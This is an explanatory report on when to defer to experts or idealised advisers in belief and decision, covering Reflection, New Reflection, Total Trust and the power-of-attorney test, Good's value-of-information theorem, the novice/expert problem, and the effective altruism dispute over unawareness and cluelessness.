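# Deferring to experts and idealised advisers when deciding what to do

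## What deferring means and how an adviser can be idealised

Deference means letting another's opinion replace or settle one's own. A patient defers when she accepts a doctor's diagnosis, and so does a walker who packs an umbrella because the forecaster expects rain. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and reasonable belief, ask when deferring is a good way to form an opinion, while decision theorists and ethicists ask when it is a good way to choose an action. Philosophers have also long asked what an idealised adviser would conclude. This adviser is a hypothetical agent, often an improved version of oneself, with more information, better reasoning or a wider view of what is possible. Ideal-adviser theorists of value hold that what is good for you is whatever such an adviser would want for you. Since 2025 the idea has also been central to a dispute about altruists who cannot foresee most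 effects of their actions.

A saver has £10,000 to put away for a year. A savings account will pay her £300 for certain. Shares in a small engineering firm will gain £2,000 if the firm wins a contract it has bid for, and lose £1,000 if it doesn't. She has a hunch that the firm will win. Her financial adviser, who follows the industry, thinks it probably won't.

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability. Suppose the saver's credence that the firm wins is 0.6 and the adviser's is 0.3. The saver's credence that the firm loses must then be 0.4. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, compare credences to weights on a scale with many arms, where putting more weight on one arm leaves less for the others. One standard reason credences should follow the rules of probability is that a person who breaks those rules, and bets accordingly, can accept a set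 of bets that loses money whatever happens.

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by that outcome's probability. The expected value of the shares is 0.6 × £2,000 − 0.4 × £1,000 = £800 on the saver's credences, and 0.3 × £2,000 − 0.7 × £1,000 = −£100 on the adviser's.

| | Firm wins | Firm loses | Expected value, saver's credences | Expected value, adviser's credences |
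|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy shares | +£2,000 | −£1,000 | £800 | −£100 |
| Savings account | +£300 | +£300 | £300 | £300 |

She and her adviser disagree about a single number, and that is enough to reverse the choice. How far she defers matters too. The options are equally good at a credence of about 0.43, so if she splits the difference with her adviser and moves to 0.45, the shares are still better by £50. Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Deferring*, calls this partial deferring, and gives the example of someone who leans towards one job while friends and family overwhelmingly favour another. Their opinion might decide a close call without overturning a clear preference.

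### Believing an adviser and doing what the adviser recommends

The saver could defer to her adviser in belief, by adopting 0.3 as her own credence, or in decision, by opening the savings account because the adviser recommends it. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, illustrates complete deference in belief with a person who relies entirely on a local forecaster about the weather. On the supposition that the forecaster's probability for rain is 60 per cent, the person's probability for rain is also 60 per cent.

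Deferring in belief often settles the decision, but not always. Bennett (2022), in *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, adapts a clinical case in which a woman learns that she has breast cancer, with no sign that it has spread. Her doctor explains the treatment options, and she accepts the information without checking it elsewhere. The doctor then recommends surgery, radiation and chemotherapy, and warns that the chemotherapy will cause months of great discomfort. The woman has recently divorced and gone back to work, and she may reasonably think that the doctor has underrated how much her job matters to her, or has considered only health risks. She can then believe everything the doctor tells her about the cancer and still decline the advice, with no fault in her reasoning.

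Bennett requires only that she have good reason to think the doctor understands what she cares about and recommends on that basis. The doctor need not share her values or make the same choice personally. The saver's values may also differ from her adviser's. If the engineering firm belongs to her sister, the adviser may be right about the contract but wrong about what she should do with the money.

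In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) use the slogan "deferring opinions is deferring decisions". On their account, you defer to an expert when you would rather have any decision made with the expert's credences than with your own, which they compare to granting power of attorney. (They call the condition your opinions must meet for this to hold Total Trust.) In their model, the expert supplies only the probabilities, and the values attached to the outcomes stay those of the person deferring. So Bennett's patient could grant her doctor this power of attorney and still turn down the chemotherapy, because the doctor's probabilities combined with her values may favour something else. The slogan conflicts with the cancer case only if "the decision" includes the choice of what to care about.

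Deference can also be limited to particular subjects. Dorst and colleagues point out that you defer to the weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

People sometimes defer for reasons unrelated to who knows better. An employee may do a job the boss's way because that is the arrangement, while privately thinking another way is better. Cotton-Barratt calls this deferring to authority, and warns that people who confuse it with deferring to knowledge can end up believing things that were only working assumptions. This report is about cases where the adviser seems better placed to judge.

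### Asking an adviser and imagining one

The saver can telephone her adviser, explain her circumstances, hear the answer and ask the reasons for it. Cotton-Barratt describes how such exchanges can fail. The person deferring may have too much context to convey, or the right answer may have too much detail for the adviser to send back. Deferring can then lead to a worse decision even when the adviser is the better judge. In the extreme case, the two don't communicate at all. Cotton-Barratt imagines Sarah deferring to what she supposes Aditi would say about her situation, based on an article she has read, and calls this deferring with "zero bandwidth".

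A decider can never consult an idealised adviser, such as a perfectly rational version of herself, so she has to work out the advice on her own. With a real adviser, the main risk is picking the wrong person or misunderstanding what they say. An imagined adviser carries the further risk that the decider mistakes her own hunch for advice and gives it more authority than it deserves. The advantage is that she can specify the adviser however she likes.

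The line between the two is less sharp than it looks. Elga has a second forecaster case, in which she is skilled and sober and puts the chance of rain at about 5 per cent, but you have been secretly seeding the clouds. Copying her 5 per cent would be a mistake, and so would ignoring her. Elga's answer is that you should adopt, roughly, the probability she would have if she knew about the seeding. In symbols, where $P'$ stands for the forecaster's credences, $H$ for rain and $X$ for what you know and she doesn't:

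$$P(H \mid \text{adviser has } P') = P'(H \mid X)$$

Elga calls an adviser treated this way a guru, and keeps the word "expert" for someone whose credences you adopt as they stand. The forecaster is a real person, but she may never have voiced her opinion about the chance of rain given secret cloud-seeding. Unless you tell her about the seeding, you have to work out what that opinion would be.

### More evidence, better reasoning, wider awareness

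Telling the forecaster about the seeding improves her evidence but not her skill. Elga also describes a forecaster who has plenty of meteorological information but is very drunk. More data would do little to help her. She needs to sober up and reason properly from the data she already has.

Someone with good evidence and sound reasoning can still leave something out. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a conservationist who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and cares only about eradicating weeds and pests. She can release a moth that may eat the cactus, or carry on uprooting it by hand. She considers only two possibilities, that the moth eats the cactus and that it doesn't, and has credence 0.9 that it does. If, for illustration, eradication is worth 10, a wasted release −1, and carrying on as before 0, then releasing the moth has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9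 and looks clearly better than carrying on.

What she has not considered is that the moth might itself become a pest and eat native plants. Suppose that this would cost 40, and that its probability is p. The expected value of release falls to 8.9 − 40p, which is negative once p passes about 22 per cent. Further trials of the moth's appetite for cactus would not put that term into her calculation, and neither would checking her arithmetic. She needs to become aware of the possibility first. (The moth that Australians released in the 1920s did eradicate the cactus. Some other pest controls introduced there ended badly.)

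An adviser can therefore have more evidence, better reasoning or wider awareness without having the other two. The drunk forecaster lacks judgement despite having the information, and the other forecaster has good judgement but doesn't know about the seeding. The conservationist could have both information and judgement, as far as her model goes, and still be unaware of the pest problem. If she does think of it, she may still have no idea what p is.

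They also overlap. Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision at hand without further reflection or evidence-gathering. By this definition, someone who has forgotten a possibility is unaware of it, even if an hour's hard thought might bring it back to mind. Someone who counted that hour as better reasoning would draw the boundary between awareness and reasoning elsewhere.

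The phrase "ideal adviser" can therefore refer to different kinds of agent. Clifton (2025), in *Whose expected value?*, describes one that has exactly our evidence but is a vastly more powerful reasoner and is aware of an exhaustive and extremely fine-grained set of hypotheses. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, a 2026 essay, relies on a researcher who has examined evidence that the decider cannot inspect. Learning what one of these advisers thinks would not tell you what the other thinks.

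### Uncertainty and unawareness

The saver's table lists two possibilities, and she doesn't know which is true. Expected value handles this uncertainty directly. Each possibility has a value and a probability, so a gain in one can be traded off against a loss in the other.

Unawareness is a defect in the list. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) distinguishes two forms. Some possible outcomes, like the moth turning into a pest, have not occurred to the decider at all. She has conceived of others too coarsely to evaluate them precisely. The saver's "firm wins" column is coarse in this way, because it covers both winning the contract at a healthy price and winning it with a bid so low that the work ruins the firm. She wrote £2,000 at the top of the column without distinguishing the two, and the single figure hides that omission.

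People can choose well despite being unaware of an important consideration, but a good result is then partly luck. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people thought imported coal was a viable alternative. The effect of burning coal on the climate played no part in the decision, since the possibility was not widely recognised until the 1970s. Steele and Stefánsson judge that hydropower was still arguably the right choice, even though the people who chose it were unaware of one of the best reasons for it.

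Someone who is unaware of some possibilities can still suspect that she is. She can't predict which possibility will surprise her next, but Steele and Stefánsson observe that people learn which situations tend to produce surprises. A conservationist who knows the history of introduced species, for example, has good reason to suspect that her list of possibilities is incomplete. How much this suspicion helps is contested. DiGiovanni holds that we can at least specify the outcomes we are trading off under uncertainty, but not under unawareness. As DiGiovanni summarises their view, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill think unawareness poses no more fundamental a challenge than ordinary uncertainty, because in both cases we lack information but can still make trade-offs.

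### The claim and the objection

Effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can, often speak of "the" expected value of a charity or a career, as though it were a fact to be discovered. Clifton finds this puzzling, because expected values are usually taken to depend on somebody's credences. The shares had an expected value of £800 on the saver's credences and −£100 on her adviser's, and neither figure is "the" expected value. Clifton proposes that the phrase refers to the value that the ideal agent, who has our evidence but reasons far better than we do, would assign.

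This rests on a more general claim, that acting on what an idealised agent would choose tracks expected value. Part of the claim is true by Clifton's definition, since the ideal agent's assessment determines what the expected value is. The substantive part concerns ordinary deciders, who never see that assessment and have to act on their beliefs about it. If they do this carefully, the claim goes, they will have grounds for thinking one option better than another in expectation. Clifton doesn't require them to produce numbers, only comparative judgements such as "I expect this intervention to be better than that one".

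DiGiovanni objects to that step. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we cannot say how our idealised selves would compare the options. Advising the conservationist to do what someone who had thought of everything would do does not help her if she has no idea what that person would have thought of. The objection is one premise of what DiGiovanni calls the unawareness argument, which concludes that an impartial concern for total consequences, across the whole cosmos, never justifies preferring one action to another. The argument does not rule out other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion.

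A reader commenting on *A challenge to Premise 1* writes that if an expert is a somewhat more idealised agent and says that A is better than B, believing the expert perhaps brings us closer to choices with better expected value. But the reader adds that this expected value would require a fully correct model of an action's effects until the end of time, and that experts are as clueless about that as anyone. The reader treats trust in a financial adviser as a different kind of problem.

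In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it drew 76 essays. The judges, Clifton, DiGiovanni and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, gave first place, worth $2,500, to an essay by Elliott Thornley. They chose not to award a separate "outlier" prize of up to $50,000.

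## Testing whether an adviser should decide for you

Suppose the saver's financial adviser offers to manage the £10,000 for her, and she has to accept or refuse before hearing what the adviser thinks of any investment. Dorst and colleagues propose a power-of-attorney test that generalises this offer. An expert passes if, whatever the decision, you would let them make it for you without first hearing their opinion, using their credences and your values.

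To apply the test you need opinions about the expert's opinions. Write $\pi$ for your own credences now, and $P$ for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be. For each view the expert might hold, you ask how likely the expert is to hold it, and how likely the various outcomes would be if so. That lets you work out what you should expect from the policy of doing whatever is best on the expert's credences. The expert passes if, for every set of options, this policy is worth at least as much as any single option you could pick for yourself:

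$$E_\pi(S) \ge E_\pi(O)$$

Here $S$ is the policy, $O$ is any option on the list, and $E_\pi$ is expected value calculated from your credences. Nobody can check every possible decision, so a rule that relates your credences directly to the expert's would help.

### Copying the expert's credences

The best-known rule is the Reflection principle. On the supposition that the expert has certain credences, you adopt them. If $\rho$ is one particular set of credences that the expert might have, and the dot stands for any proposition, then

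$$\pi(\cdot \mid P = \rho) = \rho$$

This is how the person in Elga's example treats the local forecaster. Any expert you reflect this way also passes the power-of-attorney test. But the rule fails for experts who are not fully certain of their own expertise, whom Dorst and colleagues call modest.

A house buyer wants to defer to the better of two surveyors, Ann and Ben, but doesn't know which one is better. Ann's credence that she is the better surveyor is 0.7, while Ben's credence that Ann is better is 0.4. The buyer knows both credences. "The expert" is therefore a description that, for all the buyer knows, might fit either surveyor.

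Suppose the expert's credence that Ann is better is 0.7. By Reflection, the buyer's credence on that supposition should be 0.7 as well. But only Ann has that credence, so on that supposition the expert is Ann, and the buyer should be certain that Ann is better. Her credence can't be both 0.7 and 1. (The numbers come from Dorst and colleagues, who use them for a case in which the evidence is ambiguous and it is unclear how confident one ought to be.)

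The same contradiction arises whenever you leave open that the expert might be modest. Yet the buyer has good reason to use the expert's credences. Suppose she is 50-50 on whether Ann or Ben is better. If Ann is better, the expert has credence 0.7 that she is, and if Ben is better, the expert has credence 0.6 that he is. Either way the expert is closer to the truth than the buyer is, so she should be happy to bet with the expert's credences. This expert passes the test, and Reflection wrongly rules out deferring to the expert.

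Several philosophers, including Elga, have proposed a repair. Dorst (2016), in *Evidence*, illustrates the reasoning behind it with three engineers who share the same evidence about whether a plane is safe. One has credence 0.9 that it is, another has 0.5, and the third, Mil, has 0.7. Mil was inclined to think that the controls don't handle smoothly, but raised her credence out of respect for her more confident colleague. If she learned that 0.7 had been the rational credence and that her colleagues' credences had not, she would lose her reason for raising hers and should drop to 0.6. So if you suppose that Mil's credence is the rational one, you should move to 0.6 too, because you are supposing something that Mil doesn't know.

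The repaired rule is New Reflection. On the supposition that the expert has certain credences, you adopt the credences the expert would have on learning that fact:

$$\pi(\cdot \mid P = \rho) = \rho(\cdot \mid P = \rho)$$

This removes the contradiction about the surveyors. If Ann learned that she was the expert, she would become certain that she was the better surveyor. The buyer's credence that Ann is the better surveyor, supposing she is the expert, is also 1.

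But suppose each surveyor thinks the other is probably better. Ann's credence that she is better is 0.2, and Ben's credence that Ann is better is 0.8. New Reflection still holds, because either of them would become certain on learning who is better. Before learning this, though, the better surveyor, whether Ann or Ben, is 80 per cent confident that the other is better. Dorst and colleagues call such an adviser an anti-expert.

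Suppose someone offers the buyer an even-money bet of £1 on which surveyor is better. The expert, whether Ann or Ben, backs the other surveyor and loses. Letting the expert choose therefore costs the buyer £1 for certain, while choosing for herself at 50-50 has an expected value of zero. Every expert who passes the test satisfies New Reflection, but so do some who would lose every bet, because the rule constrains only what the expert would think once informed, and the expert has to decide without that information.

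### Moving to the same side as the expert

Total Trust is weaker than Reflection and stronger than New Reflection. It concerns estimates of quantities, such as the amount of rain next week or the payout of an investment. For any quantity $X$ and any threshold $t$, with $E(X)$ for the expert's estimate of $X$,

$$E_\pi(X \mid E(X) \ge t) \ge t$$

In words, if you suppose that the expert's estimate is at least $t$, yours should be at least $t$ too. For example, if you learn that the forecaster expects at least 5 millimetres of rain, you should also expect at least 5 millimetres, though your figure doesn't have to match the forecaster's.

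The looser wording allows for modest experts. An expert may learn something from discovering that her own estimate is high, but plausibly this could only raise the estimate. In the first surveyor case, if the buyer supposes that the expert's credence in Ann is at least 0.7, the buyer's own credence in Ann is 1, which is above 0.7. In the anti-expert case, an expert whose credence in Ann is at least 0.8 must be Ben, so on that supposition the buyer's credence in Ann falls to zero and Total Trust fails.

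Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust an expert exactly when the expert passes the power-of-attorney test. A lottery ticket illustrates one half of the proof. Suppose the expert will value the ticket at either £10 or £5, but if you learned that she valued it at £10, you would value it at only £8. You then fail to totally trust her. If the choice is between the ticket and £9 in cash, she would take the ticket only when she values it at £10, and in that case you expect it to be worth £1 less than the cash. You therefore expect to do better by keeping the decision and taking the £9. Any failure of Total Trust yields a decision of this kind. The converse, that Total Trust is enough for every decision, is harder to prove.

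It matters that the rule covers payouts as well as propositions. Dorst's earlier rule covered only propositions. Roughly, if the evidence makes something likely, then it is likely. He later conjectured that this rule was equivalent to the power-of-attorney test, but the 2021 paper, which he co-wrote, disproves the conjecture with a counterexample. In it, a gamble pays 29, −3 or −13 depending on which of three possibilities is true. Your credences in the three are 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, so you expect to lose 0.26 and would refuse. The expert might have any of three sets of credences, and the gamble has a positive expected value on every one of them. You therefore know in advance that the expert would accept a gamble you think is bad, even though your credences satisfy the rule about propositions.

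You can also check for trust by looking at the credences themselves. Dorst and colleagues show that two conditions are together necessary and sufficient, and for the surveyors both reduce to comparing a few numbers. First, your credence must be an average of the credences the expert might have, so the buyer's must lie between 0.4 and 0.7. If she were 90 per cent sure that Ann is better, every possible expert would be less sure than she is, and she would want to keep some bets for herself. Second, each possible expert's credence must lie between the credence that person would have on learning that they were the expert and the other candidate's credence. Ann's 0.7 lies between 1 and 0.4, and Ben's 0.4 lies between 0 and 0.7. In the anti-expert case, Ann's 0.2 does not lie between 1 and 0.8, so the second condition fails.

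### Trusting a forecaster about rain

Most real experts deserve trust only on some questions. If you restrict Total Trust to one question, you get a further kind of deference, where you would let the expert decide for you but wouldn't copy her credence, even if she has no doubts about herself.

Take a forecaster, Alice, whose credence in rain tomorrow will be 1, 0.75, 0.25 or 0. You have the following opinions about her.

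| Alice's credence in rain | How likely you think she is to have it | Your credence in rain if she does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0 |

Your overall credence in rain is 0.08 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.7 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.4. You don't reflect Alice, because if you learned that her credence was 0.75, yours would become 0.7. But you do trust her about rain. If you learned that her credence was at least 0.75, yours would become (0.08 + 0.28) ÷ 0.48 = 0.75, and if you learned that it was at least 0.25, yours would become about 0.59. With a single question, the rule must also hold for "at most", and it does. For instance, if you learned that her credence was at most 0.25, yours would fall to about 0.08.

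A bet that wins 7 if it rains and loses 18 if it doesn't is worth taking only if the probability of rain is above 18 ÷ 25 = 0.72.

If you decide alone, your credence is 0.4, so you decline the bet and get 0. If Alice decides for you, she accepts when her credence is 1 or 0.75. When it is 1, which has probability 0.08, you win 7. When it is 0.75, which has probability 0.40, your own credence given hers is 0.7, so you value the bet at 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 18 = −0.5. Letting her decide is therefore worth 0.08 × 7 − 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.36. If you instead hear her credence and then decide yourself, you accept only when hers is 1, because 0.7 is just short of the credence the bet requires. That is worth 0.08 × 7 = 0.56.

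For any other bet on rain, letting Alice decide would likewise be at least as good as deciding without her. If a bet is worth taking when the probability of rain is at least $b$, Alice takes it when her credence is at least $b$. Because you trust her, your credence in rain given that she takes the bet is also at least $b$, so you expect her to do at least as well as someone who always declines. Given that she declines, your credence is at most $b$, so you also expect her to do at least as well as someone who always accepts.

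Alice is your superior on rain, and you would rather let her decide any bet on it than rely on what you know now. Yet your own information is still worth 0.2 on this bet, the difference between 0.56 and 0.36, because you know something about her credence of 0.75 that she doesn't take into account. If you reflected her, you would adopt her credence on hearing it, and your own information would add nothing.

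Your trust in Alice doesn't extend to every bet involving rain. Suppose the bet is cancelled unless her credence is exactly 0.75. She would still want to take it, but you would expect to lose 0.5 whenever it went ahead. To let her make decisions like this one, you would have to match her credence exactly. Trusting a self-assured expert about everything therefore amounts to reflecting her, unlike trusting her about one question. Dorst and colleagues prove the general point with their own example. They conjecture that trusting an expert's estimates on a question is always enough for handing over the decisions that depend on that question.

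### Trust and expected accuracy

An obvious reason to base a decision on someone else's credences is that you expect them to be closer to the truth than yours. A common measure of closeness is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Your credence of 0.4 has an expected error of 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. Given your opinions about Alice, her expected error is 0.1175, and yours after hearing from her would be very slightly lower, at 0.116.

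There are many other measures, and the ones that Dorst and colleagues count as reasonable are all strictly proper, meaning that everyone expects their own estimate to score better than any other particular estimate. Plain distance is not strictly proper, because if your credence is 0.4, you would expect a better score from misreporting it as 0 than from announcing 0.4. Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust an expert's estimate of a quantity exactly when you expect it to be at least as accurate as your own on every reasonable measure.

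The word "every" is essential. Suppose another forecaster has credence 0.9 in rain half the time, and you think it rains on 80 per cent of those occasions. The other half of the time her credence is 0.4, and you think it never rains. Your own credence is again 0.4. Measured by squared distance, her expected error is 0.165 and yours is 0.24, so she looks clearly better. But suppose she is offered a bet that wins 15 if it rains and loses 85 if it doesn't. She accepts when her credence is 0.9, and you then expect to lose 0.2 × 85 − 0.8 × 15 = 5. You would rather decline the bet yourself. The probabilities are from Dorst and colleagues, who give them as an abstract example. A measure that gave most of its weight to credences between 0.8 and 0.9 would reveal the fault, but squared distance weights all credences equally, so her greater accuracy elsewhere outweighs it.

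Some philosophers argue that squared distance is the only correct measure of accuracy. If they are right, you can expect someone to be more accurate than you and still have reason not to let them decide for you. Dorst and colleagues treat this as a point in favour of allowing many measures, since we naturally explain trust in an expert's decisions by the expert's accuracy. Someone with independent grounds for preferring squared distance won't be persuaded, because they can accept that expecting an expert to be more accurate isn't always enough reason to let the expert decide. This dispute doesn't affect the power-of-attorney test, which is equivalent to Total Trust however accuracy is measured.

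The theorem uses a separate accuracy score for each quantity an expert estimates. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) looks for a corresponding result that uses a single score for the accuracy of all the expert's estimates together.

### Free information

In the bet on rain, the best course was to hear Alice's credence and then decide. The statistician I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 that explains why. For someone who maximises expected value in the standard way, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it if there is some chance that the information would change the choice for the better. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Hosiasson had made a similar argument in 1931 and that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note.

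Ahmed and Salow set out the assumptions in *Don't Look Now*. Getting the information must not use up money or time, make you miss other opportunities, or affect the events the outcome depends on. You must learn from it which one of a set of mutually exclusive possibilities, together covering every case, is true. And you must know that you will respond by conditionalising, which means that your new credence in rain will be the credence you previously had in rain supposing that what you have now learned was true.

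The proof works because once you know Alice's credence, you can choose the best option separately for each of the four cases. You could still choose the same option in all four, so this flexibility can't reduce the expected value. Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximise national income. If it can set a different tax regime in each state, it can do at least as well as with the best single national regime.

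This argument applies even if the source is untrustworthy. The house buyer would lose £1 by letting the anti-expert choose her bet, but if she heard the anti-expert's opinion first, she would back the other surveyor and win £1. Under Good's assumptions, hearing an adviser and then choosing for yourself is never worse in expectation than deciding alone or delegating the decision. Delegation makes sense mainly when one of those assumptions fails, for example because the adviser has no time to explain or you would not know how to use the answer.

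Good's theorem is about expected value, so true information can still mislead you in a particular case. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines someone who thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 to her. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so she would stay in. She then learns that it isn't raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so she goes, and finds that it is windy. She gets 6, when she would have got 8 without the information. She was still right to want it, because finding out whether it was raining before choosing had an expected value of about 9.3, compared with 8 for staying in.

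More troubling cases arise when the evidence doesn't divide the possibilities into separate, non-overlapping groups. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point to any of 60 positions. At a glance, you can tell its position only to within one place on either side. If it points at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even and one is odd, so you become about 67 per cent confident that the number is even. When the number is even, you become equally confident that it is odd. Suppose you can pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the number is odd, or the same price for one that pays a dollar if it is even. Without looking, you would buy neither. If you look, you will buy the wrong ticket every time, so you should prefer not to look.

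One objection is that people can always tell what their evidence is. If you knew your evidence was "52, 53 or 54", you could work out that the hand was at 53, since no other position gives that evidence. Ahmed and Salow answer that nobody could learn something so exact from a glance, and that a supposed platitude about looking before you leap should not depend on a disputed theory of perception anyway. Pettigrew presents Total Trust as the more general principle. Gathering evidence before you choose is never worse in expectation, whatever the decision, exactly when you totally trust the credences you will have afterwards. That condition fails here because your later self is an anti-expert about whether the hand's position is odd or even.

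Good's theorem can also fail for people who don't maximise expected value. In Pettigrew's example, a ball is drawn from an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win a million pounds if the ball is red than if it is black, but would also rather win if it is yellow or black than if it is yellow or red, choosing the known odds both times. If they learned that the ball was not yellow, both choices would be between red and black, and they could not keep both preferences. So in one of the two cases they would pay to avoid learning whether the ball was yellow. *Can free evidence be bad?* reports that the theorem also doesn't carry over to people with imprecise beliefs.

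### What the test takes for granted

Alice's decisions were worth having because she used your values. Suppose she had the same credences but counted your loss as 2 instead of 18. She would then take the bet at any credence above about 0.22, including 0.25, where it loses 13 on average by your values. The value of letting her decide would fall from 0.36 to −2.24, even though she would be just as skilled a forecaster. The test takes your values as given, but a human adviser with power of attorney has to know them and be willing to act on them.

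The test also assumes that the expert chooses from the same list of options as you do, and that the terms of each option don't depend on what the expert thinks. Dorst and colleagues note that if this condition fails, you can expect to lose by deferring to someone who passes the test. Imagine a bookmaker who can see Alice's credence and sells a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, always at the highest price she would pay. When her credence is 0.75, you pay 75p for a ticket you think is worth 70p, and when it is 0.25, you pay 25p for one you think is worth 20p. You would expect to lose about 3p a ticket on average, despite trusting her about rain. People also often seek advice because an adviser may suggest something they hadn't thought of doing, and the fixed list leaves this out.

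Finally, you and the expert must have credences over the same set of possibilities, and you must be able to say how likely each possibility is if the expert holds a given view. The saver can at least attempt this, because she and her adviser are both thinking about whether the firm wins the contract. The conservationist has never considered that her moth might become a pest. A biologist who has considered it may be exactly the person to ask, but the conservationist can't use the test to find that out, because her credences don't cover the outcome that makes the biologist's advice valuable.

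## Judging whether a real expert passes the test

The power-of-attorney test relies on opinions you already have about an expert and isn't a method for forming them. Elga separates judging how competent an adviser is from deciding what to do with her advice once you have made that judgement. He addresses the second question and sets the first aside as a huge matter that varies from field to field, since judging a dentist is unlike judging a maths professor or a gossipy neighbour.

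The people who most need an expert are usually the least able to assess one. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a fake. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls the modern version the novice/expert problem. A novice hears two supposed experts contradict each other. She has no opinions on the subject that she would rely on, and she must decide before she could become an expert. The problem is whether she could still have good reason to trust one of them more than the other.

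### Signs a novice can use

Goldman thinks a layperson can sometimes judge whether an expert passes the test, and lists five kinds of evidence she could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of bias, and track records.

The experts' arguments are of limited use to a novice, because she usually can't tell whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. She can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never replies, which is some sign of who knows more. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression.

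Agreement from other experts looks more solid, but its value depends on how they came to agree. Suppose a patient is 50-50 on whether a mole is harmless. Her doctor would call it harmless 80 per cent of the time if it were, and 20 per cent of the time if it weren't. When he does call it harmless, her odds rise by a factor of 4 and her credence goes up to 0.8. Then a second doctor agrees. Write $H$ for the mole being harmless, and $X$ and $Y$ for the first and second doctor believing that it is. The two opinions together should multiply her original odds by

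$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not-}H)}$$

If the second doctor examined the mole separately and is just as reliable, the right-hand fraction is also 4, and the patient's credence rises to about 0.94. But if she only glanced at her colleague's notes, and would have agreed with him just as often if he were wrong, the fraction is 1 and the patient's credence should stay at 0.8. For the same reason, a guru's opinion gains no support from a thousand disciples who would agree with whatever he said.

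Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The calculation treats the first doctor's reliability as already known, but if his colleagues copy him because he has so often been right, their copying is evidence about his reliability. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, also reports the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's point that real experts check each other's work at least a little, so a larger consensus normally counts for more.

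Bias is often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may be due to companies paying for studies of their most promising drugs, rather than to bias. Even so, a novice who knows nothing about a study except its sponsor has a reason to discount a company-sponsored report.

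Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A novice can often check an expert's answers without having the expert's knowledge, because many questions get easier to answer with time. Almost nobody can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. If an astronomer keeps getting such questions right in advance, a novice can infer that the astronomer knows something, without learning any astronomy. A novice can make the same inference about someone who repeatedly predicts what will fix a broken air conditioner. Once she has identified a few experts in this way, she can extend some trust to the people they train and recommend.

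### Disputes that don't go away

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that these are real signs of reliability and that people use them, but denies that they help a novice who truly doesn't know whom to trust. In the public dispute over climate change, both sides have fluent speakers and people with excellent credentials. Most climate scientists are on one side, but the dissenters attribute this to groupthink. To judge that accusation, you would have to know how much scientists in the field ought to rely on one another. All scientists rely on others to some extent (a biologist takes much of evolutionary theory on trust), and Levy argues that only someone who knows the field can say when that reliance is excessive.

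Levy has similar doubts about track records. If your brakes work after a visit to the garage, you know the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether you needed new ones. Economists and epidemiologists disagree about whether lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic did more good than harm, so a novice can't judge either group by how its advice turned out. Levy compares a novice who tries to settle such disputes to an expert who makes confident claims outside her own field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. He thinks the signs of expertise only let us extend trust from sources we already trust to new ones, so someone who starts out trusting the wrong people will use the same signs to trust more of them.

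This is a good argument about disputes that persist, but Levy himself says that disputes tend not to last when the record is clear and easy to understand. Many everyday decisions involve records like that. The saver can ask her financial adviser which firms he expected to win contracts over the past five years, then check whether they did. But Goldman admits that a juror listening to rival expert witnesses can't research their records. The two philosophers disagree more about which novices to worry about than about what novices can do.

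When the experts are split, a novice could also decline to take sides. Worsnip describes Michael Huemer's argument that if the experts haven't settled a question, an outsider is even less likely to settle it alone, so she should suspend judgement. This is reasonable advice about belief, but it doesn't tell her whether to have the operation. She also has to know that the split is real, and the dissenters Levy describes are trying to make a lopsided dispute look even.

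### When experience produces skill

A novice can also ask whether anyone could have become good at the task. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, concludes that an expert's intuition deserves trust if two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues about what will happen, and the expert must have had a proper chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, and Klein had spent his studying the skill of people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

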